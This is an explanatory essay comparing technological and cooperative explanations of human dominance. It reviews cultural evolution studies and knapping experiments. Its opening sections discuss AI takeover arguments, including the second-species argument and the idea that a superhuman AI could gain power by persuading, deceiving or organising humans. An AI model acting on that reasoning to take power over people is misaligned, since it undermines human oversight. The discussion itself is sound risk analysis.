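# Technology, cooperation and socially transmitted know-how in arguments about human dominance and AI takeover

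## What does it mean to say humans rule by technology or by cooperation?

People who argue about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could take control away from humanity often start by comparing humans with other animals. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their future depends far more on what people do than on what gorillas do. If machines came to have similar power over humans, humans might lose their say over the future in the same way. Writers on AI risk call this the second-species argument. Anyone who uses it has to explain what put humans in charge. Some credit technology, others credit cooperation, and some reply that the choice is false because humans built their technology by teaching, copying and working with one another.

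### The second-species argument

*Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 AI Impacts wiki page by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, sets out a three-step argument that AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning a risk of human extinction or of some comparably permanent loss. First, humans dominate other animals primarily because of their superior cognitive abilities. Second, if another "species" appeared with cognitive abilities superior to humans', humans would therefore lose control over the future, and the future would lose most of its value. Third, AI will be that species. Humans dominate in the fairly modest sense that when they and other animals want the same land for different purposes, the humans tend to get their way.

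AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who finds this the most succinct argument for AI risk but "very far from airtight logic". It also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls the worry the gorilla problem, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks why chimpanzees never flicked the off switch on humanity. Bostrom answers that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would do the same.

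The comparison concerns only ability, so it gives no reason to think that a more able machine would want to push humans aside. Richard Ngo offers a reason in *AGI safety from first principles* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the breadth of human thought). He argues that such systems will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals that will by default differ from what humans want. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, instead class AI with electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as "akin to a separate species".

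AI Impacts also lists objections to the claim that cognitive ability explains dominance. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but it is hard to see how they have dominated moths. Calculators are better at arithmetic than any human, but they don't dominate anyone. The objection most relevant here is that human dominance may come from the ability to communicate and to store information in culture and artifacts, and plausibly does not come from the cognitive abilities of individual humans at all.

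Chapman makes the same point with a timeline in *Better without AI*. He writes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. This was apparently due to cultural evolution (gradual change in what groups of people know and do), without any rise in innate intelligence. The dating depends on what counts as power. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, point out that humans have spread across the globe in the last 60,000 years and now occupy a wider range than any other land species. Much of that spread happened long before the period Chapman describes. Either date is late enough to count against the simple story that a bigger brain brought power at once.

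AI Impacts words the first premise differently in its broader *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, which attributes humans' position to "superior cognitive and coordination abilities". A caption there describes an orangutan using a stick to get juice, while humans use tools, structures and coordinated behaviour to control the orangutan. The caption includes both technology and cooperation but doesn't indicate which of them keeps the orangutan under human control.

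### Why people ask which ability did the work

According to the second-species argument, an AI system becomes dangerous when it exceeds humans at whatever gave humans their power. The phrase "cognitive abilities" is too broad to identify that source of power, since it includes arithmetic, toolmaking and flattery. The history of how humans became dominant is therefore of interest, because if one ability made humans dominant, that ability seems to be the one to fear in a machine.

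If humans came to dominate through engineering, the AI system to worry about is one that can design weapons, run factories and invent new machines better than people can, and it might be dangerous even if it were very bad at dealing with people. If humans rose by cooperating, the system to worry about is one that can persuade people, strike bargains with them, deceive them or organise them. A system that is brilliant at engineering but that nobody would supply, obey or trust then looks much less threatening. Safety researchers would test for different things depending on which explanation they accepted. They might also make different guesses about timing, if machines become good at talking to people well before they can run a factory, or the other way round.

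The *technological route* to power means gaining it by controlling the physical world with tools, machines and the knowledge behind them. The *cooperative route* means gaining it because the members of a group coordinate, share and divide work.

### The technological answer

The idea that tools made humans what they are is about as old as the theory of evolution. In 1864, Alfred Russel Wallace argued that tools, weapons and clothing shield the human body from the direct action of natural selection, so humans keep up with a changing world by advancing mentally (Hawks, *All the hominins made tools*). Darwin also considered tools and weapons highly important, but he put more emphasis on what links humans to other animals.

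A blunter statement comes from *Tools and Human Evolution*, a 1960 Scientific American article by the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn. Elmore (1988), in *The Coevolution of the Hominid Brain and Tools*, quotes its central claim that the success of very simple tools "started the whole trend of human evolution" and led to present-day civilisation. Washburn argued that small-brained apes that walked upright already made tools, and that the tools then changed which bodies natural selection favoured. Scholars had previously supposed that humans evolved almost to their present form before discovering tools. In Washburn's account, males had used large canine teeth to defend the group, but once groups defended themselves with tools, large canines lost their purpose and later generations had smaller ones. He thought tools had similar effects on the hand, the pelvis and the brain. Elmore describes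 the result as a feedback cycle in which better tools required a more elaborate brain, which in turn produced better tools.

Washburn was explaining where human beings came from, which is a slightly different question from why they now dominate. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a version of the argument closer to the AI debate. It describes humans as soft animals without armour, claws or venom that ended up with steel, fighter jets, nuclear explosions and the means to alter DNA. Yudkowsky is responding to readers who think an AI could do nothing of interest over the internet until somebody built it a robot body. He replies that early humans had no steel either, and no bodily means of making any.

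Yudkowsky's examples are mostly technological, but he credits intelligence with more than engineering. He mocks people who contrast intelligence with charm "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain", and he counts money among the things that human minds imagined into existence. He therefore doesn't choose between technology and cooperation, because on his view a single faculty in the individual brain produces both machines and social success. The argument about learning and culture discussed below also gives them a common source, but places it outside any individual brain.

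### The cooperative answer

The historian Yuval Noah Harari is the best-known defender of the cooperative answer. In *Why humans run the world*, Harari (2015) argues that humans control the world because "we are the only animal that can cooperate flexibly in ...". He writes that if he were put on an island with a chimpanzee, he would bet on the chimpanzee to survive better. But he thinks 1,000 humans would easily beat 1,000 chimpanzees, because that many chimpanzees can't act together effectively.

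Both parts of the phrase "flexibly in large numbers" are needed. Bees cooperate in large numbers but rigidly, so a hive cannot change its social system in response to a new threat. Wolves and chimpanzees are more flexible but cooperate only with individuals they know well. Harari argues that humans can cooperate flexibly with strangers because they believe the same invented stories. He counts gods, nations, human rights and money as fictions, and strangers who accept the same fiction can follow the same laws or trade with each other. For example, a dollar bill can buy bananas because millions of people believe it has value.

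Harari's contests are thought experiments, and he reports no test of them. He also doesn't say what the thousand humans are carrying. If they have spears, the spears would seem to explain part of their victory. If they have nothing, it is less obvious that they would win than he makes it sound.

Harari has since applied the thesis directly to AI. In a January 2026 session at Davos, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he briefly addressed the rival answer, technology. He said that engineers can make weapons and soldiers can wield them, but anyone who wants an army must first use words to convince thousands of strangers to cooperate. He called this use of words "our superpower", and he expects AI to take it from us.

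### Three things "cooperation" can mean

Most of the difficulty in comparing these answers comes from the word "cooperation", which people use for at least three activities.

*Social learning* means learning from other individuals or from things they have made, and it includes imitation, teaching and verbal instruction. *Know-how* is practical knowledge of how to make or do something, whether or not anyone can explain why it works. Over many generations, social learning can produce *cumulative culture*, which is know-how that people have improved step by step until no single person could have invented it alone. For example, Elmore reports the archaeologist André Leroi-Gourhan's measurements of how much cutting edge toolmakers got from a kilogram of rock, which rose from 40 centimetres with an early pebble tool to 10 metres with the blades of the late Old Stone Age. The measurements show that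 tools improved, but not how each generation passed its methods to the next.

People work together when they pursue a task jointly, coordinate what they do, and perhaps divide up work that none of them could manage alone. This is what Harari means by mass cooperation, and what the cooperative route refers to. A person can learn from others without working with them. Someone who takes apart an old boot to see how a dead stranger stitched it is learning socially, but the two are not working together in any ordinary sense.

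*Social skill* is the ability to understand, persuade, deceive or bargain with other agents, including those outside one's own group who may have opposed interests. A fraudster needs a lot of it but does not need to cooperate with the victim. If Harari is right that no chimpanzee will give up a banana in return for a promise of bananas in heaven, influence over outsiders played very little part in the human rise over chimpanzees. Humans coordinated with one another and did not need the chimpanzees to agree to anything.

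An AI system would be in a different position because the humans it faced could read, negotiate and be fooled. Harari's Davos remarks do not address this difference. Humans built armies by using words to unite people on their own side, whereas an AI that used words to gain power over humans would, at least at first, be using them on outsiders. Evidence that humans rose by cooperating with each other may therefore be a poor guide to what an AI could do by persuading us.

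### The argument that the two routes are one

The reply that the choice is false draws on research into cultural evolution, and it runs as follows:

1. Technology gave humans their power over other species.
2. Technology requires know-how.
3. People learn know-how from one another and use it in groups.
4. So the technological route and the cooperative route are the same route.

People on both sides can accept the opening claim about technology. The anthropologist Robert Boyd, who has spent much of his career on the importance of culture, accepts it in his essay *Culture*: "Modern technology allows us to dominate the world like no other species". The essay begins with the failure of a technologically advanced party. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took a large, well-equipped British expedition to look for the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped his ship for two winters, and all 129 men died, mainly of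 starvation and scurvy. The Central Inuit had lived off the animals of the same region for at least 700 years.

The expedition shows why the argument needs its second step. Franklin's men had plenty of equipment and food all around them, but they seem to have lacked the know-how to live there. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd and his co-authors argue more generally that people may well be cleverer than other animals, but no individual is "nearly smart enough" to gather everything a person must know to stay alive in one habitat. Even in the simplest foraging societies, people depend on a vast array of tools and detailed local knowledge.

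Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue in *The cultural evolution of technology* that people learned from one another and gradually built up technologies suited to local conditions, and that this played a crucial role in humans' rapid expansion across the planet. They attribute the human advantage to how quickly cultural evolution produces useful tools, not to how complex the tools are. Until recently, they observe, the things humans made were not obviously more complex than those made by organisms with no cultural learning.

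Culture also supplied the means of living and working in groups. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, of culture, write that by the late Pleistocene, the period that ended about 12,000 years ago, humans had become highly dependent on culture both for subsistence and for the rules that organise a complex social life. A child in such a society learned how to get food and how to behave towards other people by the same general means, from the people around it. For someone who holds that the two routes are one, this is the heart of the matter. There never was a stock of human technology that existed apart from the groups that taught it and used it, so there is no sense in asking whether the technology or the groups did the work. (Whether the conclusion follows is a separate matter from whether the premises are true.)

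The argument extends to AI through the way developers build language models, the systems behind present-day chatbots. In the first stage, *pretraining*, a model learns to predict a very large body of text, most of it written by humans. The text includes chemistry, machine design and repair manuals, as well as negotiations, love letters, propaganda and advice on managing staff. If human engineering is a social product, then so is the engineering a model learns from human writing. A defender of the extended argument concludes that such a system acquires technical and social abilities together, and that asking which of them it would need for a takeover makes no more sense than asking which of them humans used.

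*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* states part of this view in its title, and counts such models among the means by which humans transmit and organise what they know. The paper also stresses that cultural technologies would have no effect without individuals who can perceive a changing world, revise their models of it and set themselves new goals.

After pretraining, developers also commonly use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries things and receives a reward when they succeed, without a right answer to copy. A model trained this way on engineering problems might find methods that no human had written down, and it would not have learned them from anybody. The defender can answer that the model started with what it had learned from human writing, much as a human inventor starts with an education.

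## How does know-how build up when people learn from one another?

People who learn a skill by copying usually end up worse at it than the person they copied. An apprentice who watches an expert straighten an arrow shaft will probably miss something, and whoever learns from the apprentice will miss a little more. If nothing else happened, know-how would disappear within a few generations. Anyone who thinks that human technology came from social learning has to explain how imperfect copying could leave a group more skilled than it was before.

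The best-known explanation is a mathematical model from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Henrich built it to explain a loss of technology in Tasmania, but archaeologists disagree about whether that loss happened.

### Copying the best

Henrich imagines a population in which everyone tries to learn a skill, such as making fishing nets, from the most skilled person available. Most learners end up worse than the expert, but a few may end up better because of a lucky guess, a useful mistake or an experiment that worked. The next generation then copies the best of these learners. The craft improves if that learner has surpassed the old expert and declines if nobody has.

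Exceptional learners are rare, so a large group is more likely to contain one. To work out how large the group must be, Henrich uses three quantities. N is the number of learners. α measures how far the typical copy falls short of the expert's skill, so it is large for skills that are hard to learn. β measures how widely the learners' results vary. Henrich (2006) later clarified that "skill" includes knowledge as well as dexterity.

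He assumes that the learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The peak of the curve lies α below the expert. For a curve of this shape, the best of N results lies on average β(ε + ln N) above the peak, where ln is the natural logarithm and ε is a constant of about 0.577. Adding the drop and the rise gives the expected difference between the old expert and the new one. The rest of the population moves along with its best member, so this is also the change in average skill per generation:

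change in average skill = −α + β(ε + ln N)

The first term always pulls skill down and the second pushes it up. They cancel when ln N = α/β − ε, so the smallest population that can hold on to a skill is:

N* = exp(α/β − ε)

The table works this through for four levels of difficulty, with changes in skill given in units of β.

| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed to keep the skill (N*) | Learners who beat the expert | Change per generation if N = 4,000 | Change per generation if N = 1,000 |
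|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | 1 in 400 | +2.87 | +1.48 |
| 7 | 616 | 1 in 1,100 | +1.87 | +0.48 |
| 8 | 1,674 | 1 in 3,000 | +0.87 | −0.52 |
| 9 | 4,550 | 1 in 8,100 | −0.13 | −1.52 |

A population of 1,000 gets steadily better at a skill with a ratio of 7 and steadily worse at one with a ratio of 8. The same people, in the same place and with the same intelligence, can therefore improve at one craft while they forget another. If the population falls from 4,000 to 1,000, the skill with a ratio of 8 goes from slowly improving to slowly declining.

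The more learners' mistakes vary, the larger β is and the more likely someone is to stumble on an improvement. If everyone copied perfectly, α and β would both be zero and the craft would stay the same.

In this model of social learning, people have to know whose nets are best and get close enough to watch that person work. They have no joint tasks, exchanges or shared goals, so the model doesn't require cooperation in Harari's sense.

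### The Tasmanian case

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas cut the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, isolating the islanders until Europeans began to arrive in the eighteenth century. Henrich writes that by then they had the simplest technology of any known contemporary people, with a whole toolkit of about 24 items. Men hunted with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. The islanders had no bone tools, fishhooks, nets, spear-throwers or boomerangs. For warmth, they slung wallaby skins over their shoulders and greased their skin.

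The archaeological record suggests that the islanders once had more. At the Rocky Cape site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago. The bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish may once have supplied about a fifth of the meat people ate, but fish bones had disappeared from sites across the island by 3,800 years ago. The islanders refused fish with disgust when Europeans offered it to them.

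Henrich's explanation is that isolation left fewer people to learn from. He starts with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. Leaving out children and assuming that men and women learned different skills, he gets about 1,000 learners for any one craft, or 800 without older people who were unlikely to take up anything new. He argues that 800 learners were enough for the easier skills but too few for the harder ones. Tasmanian stone tools improved slightly over the same period, as the model predicts for a simple craft.

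Henrich's model also offers a reason why lost techniques never came back. In the model, a clever individual may well reinvent the barbed spear, but the skill decays again because too few people copy it. Small populations can lose a craft by accident, if the few people who know it die without pupils, but accident alone doesn't explain why the craft stayed lost, since somebody should reinvent it sooner or later.

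Others had suggested that the islanders gave up these things because they weren't worth the trouble in a cold maritime climate. Henrich responds that people in Tierra del Fuego, which has a similar climate and lies further south, used bows, seal nets, fishing spears and sewn bark canoes. Making a bone-tipped arrow took them 14 steps and seven different tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. The comparison weakens the climate explanation, although two islands can differ in many ways besides population and contact.

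Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject most of this account. Bone points, they write, are the only artefact that the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on something rough. After giving them up, the islanders still wove baskets and built waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which are all harder to make. Henrich instead describes the canoes as crude rafts that women had to pull through cold water while swimming alongside.

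The toolkit comparison is also weak. Henrich compared the 24 Tasmanian items with hundreds of additional tools on the mainland. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology*, traced these figures to the archaeologist Rhys Jones, who had compared the Tasmanian total with a "guesstimate" for the mainland. One archaeologist has suggested that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replies that seal bones still appear in the record after fish bones stop, and that a coastal people who had never fished would be just as puzzling.

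The evidence for a general decline is therefore weak. Henrich himself writes that the Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed" most of the missing items. His model is consistent with both possibilities, but if the toolkit was always small, many other explanations fit too.

Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. In simulations where people copy the most common behaviour, or only their own parents, they find no link between population size and skill. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn a great deal from their parents, though estimates of the parents' share of craft learning run from 5% to 80%. Henrich had already considered a case where people copy the most skilled person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise. In his formula, this multiplies the change in skill by p and leaves the threshold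 where it was. But when p is zero, so that everyone copies their parents, the formula gives no change in skill over any number of generations. Henrich must therefore be assuming that children lose no skill on average when they copy their parents, which seems too optimistic for a craft that is hard to learn even from an expert.

Vaesen and colleagues add that when a skill begins to slip, people can respond without switching to an easier method. In their example, a group's daily catch with nets falls from 100 fish to 90. Its members might practise more, trade more with their neighbours, or just put up with 90 fish.

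### Do larger groups have better tools?

If Henrich is right, larger populations should tend to have more elaborate tools in other parts of the world too. Two early surveys of continental peoples found no such pattern, but they had no data on how much contact the groups had with their neighbours. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd therefore turned to islands, comparing the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of 10 island groups around the time of early European contact. The number of tool types ranged from 13 on Malekula to 71 in Hawaii, and islands with small populations had less complicated tools. They measured complexity by counting working parts. In examples given by the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counts as one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counts as 16.

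Farmers and herders show the same tendency. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) examined 40 such groups and found that those with larger populations tended to have more tools and more complex ones.

Hunter-gatherers don't fit the pattern of larger populations having more complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Only two supported population size, and both dealt with people who produced their own food. Even those two are open to doubt, because neither allowed for the fact that larger societies have more specialists, who have time to practise harder crafts. In four of the other six, only the risk of food running out was associated with more complex tools.

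According to the rival risk hypothesis, people whose food supply is precarious make tools with more parts because the extra parts make the tools work better. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that in several surveys of hunter-gatherers, risk predicted toolkit complexity better than population density did. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2019) claims that all the hunter-gatherer data favour the risk hypothesis. Vaesen and colleagues are more careful, noting that some studies found no link between risk and toolkit complexity and doubting that risk is a universal cause.

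Perhaps the most awkward case for Henrich is that of two Inuit groups in Greenland, which the anthropologist Dwight Read discusses in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*. Both made complex implements, although each had only a few hundred people to learn from. By Henrich's formula, 300 learners can keep up a skill only if its ratio of α to β is below about 6.3. Either the Inuit implements were easier to copy than they look, or the formula is wrong. It is hard to tell which without estimates of α and β for real tools, which Henrich hoped experimental archaeologists would provide. The surveys don't help much, because they count parts, and a tool with many parts isn't always the hardest to learn to make.

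Among hunter-gatherers, the evidence is mostly against the idea that population size limits technology. That evidence is compatible with people learning to make tools from one another, and the critics of the idea themselves describe hunters who learn from fathers, uncles, siblings and neighbours. A group of a few hundred Inuit that keeps complex implements in use for generations could even be evidence that a small group can pass on difficult know-how very well.

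### The collective brain

Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, extend the idea from one craft to a whole society. They call a society a collective brain because new ideas come from connections between people, much as thoughts come from connections between neurons. On this view, inventions come from lucky accidents, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas, and the large leaps come mostly from accidents and combinations. They name three factors that affect how fast a society invents.

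*Sociality* is the size of a society and how well connected its members are. A larger society has more ideas and more people to copy, and better connections let people combine those ideas. But people who are all in touch with one another can become too alike, and large groups are hard to coordinate. The authors think that countries and cities usually have too few connections and that small teams can easily have too many.

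*Transmission fidelity* is how much of a skill survives when one person learns it from another. Language, teaching and later the printing press raised it. But a field takes longer to learn as it grows, and students without a doctorate typically never reach any mathematics from after 1900. Very faithful copying can also make everybody think alike.

*Cultural trait diversity* means differences in what people believe, know and can do. The paper describes it as the most promising lever because new combinations require different ideas and skills to combine. But diversity also makes it harder for people to understand one another and agree on their goals, hence the paradox in the paper's title.

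The levers correspond loosely to the letters in Henrich's formula. Sociality raises N, fidelity lowers α, and diversity is something like β. The formula uses the logarithm of N, so doubling a population adds about 0.69β per generation whether it started with 500 people or five million. But the formula leaves out combination, which changes how much population size matters. *Greater than the sum of its parts* models separate populations that meet and combine their inventions. In this model, small changes in population size can have disproportionately large effects on how many inventions a society has, and contact between groups matters because each brings inventions the other hasn't thought of.

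Laboratory results are mixed. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues cite experiments that support the effect of sociality, but the experiment in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* does not. Volunteers made paper planes after studying planes from the previous "generation". Flight distance improved when each person had one earlier plane-maker to learn from, but not when they had two or four, even though the larger groups had better planes available to copy. An exploratory analysis suggested that too many examples had overloaded people's memories. People working alone improved about as much as those with one model, so trial and error may explain much of the improvement.

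The collective brain account can accommodate this result because it allows for too much sociality as well as too little. This flexibility is also a weakness, because if each factor can either help or hurt, nearly any outcome fits the account unless someone works out the best level of each factor in advance.

### When learning from others pays

Everything so far assumes a species that is already good at copying. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) ask how such a species could evolve in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that brains grew because they could store and manage useful knowledge, whether an animal worked it out for itself or learned it from others.

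They test the logic in a computer simulation that starts with 50 groups of ten individuals, each with a small brain and no knowledge. An individual can work things out alone, in which case how much it learns depends on the size of its brain. It can also copy a parent and later, in a longer youth, other adults. How much it learns then depends on how much those adults know and how faithfully it copies them. A bigger brain makes death more likely, while knowledge makes it less likely and lets the group grow. Brain size and the tendency to copy are inherited. The simulation runs for 200,000 generations, which they equate with the five or six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

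People can't learn much from one another until some of them have built up knowledge by themselves, because until then there is nothing worth copying. If individuals are bad at learning alone, the stock of knowledge stays too small for copying to be worthwhile. If they are very good at it and copying is unreliable, they do better to keep learning alone. Social learning takes off between these extremes, where solitary learners produce knowledge worth having and others can copy it with less effort than working it out themselves.

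According to the Cumulative Cultural Brain Hypothesis, the accumulation of know-how can reinforce itself once it is under way. More knowledge supports larger groups and larger brains, and larger groups hold more knowledge to copy. Evolution then favours a longer youth spent learning from adults other than one's parents. The hypothesis predicts that this happens only under narrow conditions. One is that reproduction must not be too unequal. If the best-informed individuals have nearly all the offspring, brains grow quickly at first, but the population loses the variety that social learning depends on and may die out.

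Richerson and Boyd treat individual learning and copying as complements. When a good new idea is rare, few people have had a chance to copy it, so most of those who adopt it work it out for themselves. Copying matters more as the idea spreads. In their account, individual learning is a source of the variety from which people later choose what to copy.

The simulation reproduces known correlations among primates, such as the one between brain size and group size. This only modestly supports the theory behind it, since the correlations were known beforehand and other theories also explain them. The simulation doesn't separate technical from social knowledge. Each individual has a quantity of "adaptive knowledge", which could be about making tools or finding water, or about deceiving, coercing or cooperating with others, and all of it helps survival in the same way. The simulation can therefore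 show how a species might acquire both kinds of know-how by the same means, but not which kind gave humans their advantage.

In a newer model, an intermediate zone appears for a different reason. Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, simulates foragers who must learn which mushrooms are safe to eat. Each species has up to six features, such as cap colour or spots, and a hidden rule determines which combinations are poisonous. The number of features foragers can take in at a glance varies from run to run. Taylor-Davies adds two newcomers, one who uses information from others and one who doesn't, to a population of 100 solitary learners and compares how long the two newcomers live.

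Social learning helps foragers most when their capacity to take in information is moderate for the difficulty of the environment. Those who take in almost nothing learn badly alone, but they gain little from neighbours who learn just as badly, while those who take in everything hardly need help. In the simplest environments, with two or three features, low-capacity foragers who changed their beliefs to match their neighbours' died sooner than those who ignored their neighbours, because one wrong hint distorted their later judgements. Foragers who only copied a neighbour's actions avoided this problem, since a bad copy affected only one meal.

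In both models, social learning spreads most easily among creatures of moderate ability, but only the 2018 simulation lets brains and knowledge grow over many generations. In the mushroom model, capacity is fixed, newborns inherit no knowledge, and the rule to be learned never gets harder, so the model explains when copying is useful but not how know-how accumulates.

Taylor-Davies also compares ways of choosing whom to copy, and finds that as capacity rises, evolution shifts from favouring those who copy the most successful forager to favouring those who follow the majority. This fits poorly with Henrich's model, where all the improvement comes from copying the best and where following the majority, if Vaesen and colleagues are right, removes the benefit of a larger population. Mushrooms may be a special case, though, because most competent foragers will correctly judge whether one is safe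 or poisonous, whereas the best net-maker in a village is always in a minority.

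## Can people make tools without learning how from others?

In Henrich's model, everyone learns a craft from someone else, so the model can't show whether a person could have worked it out alone. Researchers have tried to find out by asking volunteers to chip stones, build baskets and speed up a wheel. The results matter to the argument that technology and cooperation are a single route, which assumes that people get their know-how from one another. If someone with no teacher and nothing to copy can make a tool, the argument fails, at least for that tool.

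### Teaching beginners to chip stone

The oldest stone tools that archaeologists generally accept belong to the Oldowan, a way of working stone that appeared about 2.6 million years ago. Toolmakers struck one stone, the core, with another to break off thin, sharp flakes, which they used to butcher animals and for other cutting. Many archaeologists have supposed that early toolmakers must have learned this technique, called knapping, from one another, which would make the Oldowan the earliest evidence of anyone passing on a technical skill.

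Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, compared how well people learned stone knapping under five conditions. They arranged 184 adults in chains that each began with a trained knapper. In the reverse-engineering condition, learners had to work out the method without seeing anyone do it. In the other four, they watched someone knap, received basic teaching with very limited visual communication, were taught with gestures, or were taught with gestures and speech.

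Teaching improved how well the skill passed from person to person, but watching did not. Speech seemed to help most, judging by six measures of performance. Morgan and colleagues suggest that early toolmakers may have learned without teaching, which could help explain why Oldowan tools changed so little in roughly 700,000 years. They also think the Acheulean, the later industry known for its handaxes, may have required teaching or a simple form of language.

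The evidence for speech is weaker than that suggests. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* (Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius, 2018) points out that speech was not significantly better than gesture on any of the six measures, and that each condition had only six to eight transmission trials. Nobody's knapping improved along the chains either. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (Zwirner and Thornton, 2015) notes that teaching slowed the loss of the expert's skill but did not stop it, so these chains lost skill as Henrich's population does when it is too small to maintain the craft.

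In *Teaching to make stone tools*, Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017) set a harder task. Thirty beginners, in three groups of ten, had to copy a method in which the knapper turns the core over after each blow and strikes the next flake from the scar of the last one. One group could only watch the expert, another got help through gestures, and the third got spoken explanations. Everyone knapped first alongside the expert and then alone, using blocks of the same shape and size.

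The three groups knocked off almost the same number of flakes: 357 for those who only watched, 347 for the gesture group and 341 for the speech group. But only 13 of the watchers' flakes followed the method, compared with 112 in the gesture group and 229 in the speech group. Once the learners worked alone, the share of correct flakes fell from 59% to 5% in the gesture group and from 80% to 53% in the speech group. It seems that gestures helped people follow along, while those who had heard the rule explained could still apply some of it later.

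Speech without gestures was a poor way to teach knapping in an experiment by Cataldo and colleagues. A skilled knapper taught students for five minutes by gesture (27 people), speech (23) or both (11), and another 10 people got no instruction. The average share of usable flakes was 30% with both, 27% with gesture, 19% with speech and 15% with no instruction. The speech group was not significantly better than the untaught group on any of four measures, although with only ten untaught people the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

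The two studies used speech differently. Lombao and colleagues' learners heard explanations while watching an expert, and they had to remember a rule about the order of blows. Cataldo's students only had to produce good flakes, and it is hard to describe in words alone how a blow should feel. Speech may add a lot to a demonstration but be unable to replace it.

Cataldo and colleagues also doubt that speech evolved for teaching toolmaking. They write that hunter-gatherers almost never talk about technical matters, and that the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa spend 80% of their evening conversation on social topics and stories. They suggest that speech may have evolved for trade and for increasingly complicated dealings within and between groups. Their experiment included no social task, so it doesn't test that suggestion.

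### Working it out alone

Even the people who got the least help in these experiments had some information about the tools. The students who received no instruction from Cataldo and colleagues still read a sheet about stone tools and handled finished flakes. If better-taught people outperform them, that shows teaching helps. To show that teaching is necessary, researchers would have to cut people off from the know-how completely and find that they can't make the tools.

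In *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022) ran what they call an island test, in which people were cut off from others' know-how. They advertised for volunteers in a town in southwestern Germany and tested 28 adults, one at a time, for four hours each. The room contained a painted glass hemisphere, a river cobble, a block of granite, and a box with a window through which participants could see a reward. A rope held the box's door shut. The experimenters asked each person to get the reward using the available materials, following a script that never mentioned cutting. They asked about stone tools only after the test, to avoid giving the idea away.

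Three of the 28 turned out to have seen or tried knapping. Without prompting, all of the other 25 used at least one knapping technique, and 22 of them made a cutting tool and used it. Between them, the 25 arrived at all four techniques that archaeologists attribute to the earliest toolmakers. Some held the core in one hand and hit it with the cobble, some put it on a hard surface and hit it from above, some banged it against the granite block, and some threw things.

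Most participants didn't see the answer right away. On average, they spent 36 minutes and made about 18 other attempts, such as untwisting the rope with their fingers, before they first broke off a sharp edge. Two participants who had never heard of stone tools made their first cutting tools after 21 and 23 minutes.

Snyder and colleagues conclude that teaching in the earlier experiments may only have sped up something people could have done anyway. Lombao's experiment fits this reading fairly well, since the people who could only watch made as many flakes as everyone else, though they failed to pick up one particular method for making them.

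A single success refutes the claim that humans can't start knapping unless someone passes on the know-how. But the experiment removed only that know-how, so it doesn't show what people could do with no culture at all. All the participants were adults from a modern society, so they had presumably used knives since childhood and knew that broken glass cuts. Even the two who had never heard of stone tools would have known what a blade was for. The experimenters also chose glass that is easy to knap and put it next to a rope that kept the participant from some money. They concede that this may have steered people towards the idea of cutting, but point out that it didn't teach anyone how to knap.

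Extending the result to early toolmakers is riskier because they had smaller brains than modern humans and had never seen a knife. Snyder and colleagues claim only that early toolmakers could have reinvented knapping individually. In the "minimal culture" they propose, toolmakers might have learned from one another which stones to pick up and where to find carcasses, while each worked out knapping independently.

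The participants also remained beginners. Each flake took away a shallower part of the core's surface than Oldowan flakes did, and earlier studies had found that novices' flakes differ from both experts' flakes and archaeological ones. Snyder and colleagues suspect that practice alone could turn a beginner into an expert, but four hours is too short to test this.

Stone flakes are about the easiest case for the view that people can make tools without learning how from others. If one person can invent a particular tool in an island test, that tool falls outside cumulative culture. Testing a kayak this way would take longer than an afternoon. Franklin's men came closer to a test of Arctic survival, and they failed, but they were starving and so are not a fair sample of human ingenuity.

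### Chimpanzees with the same kind of box

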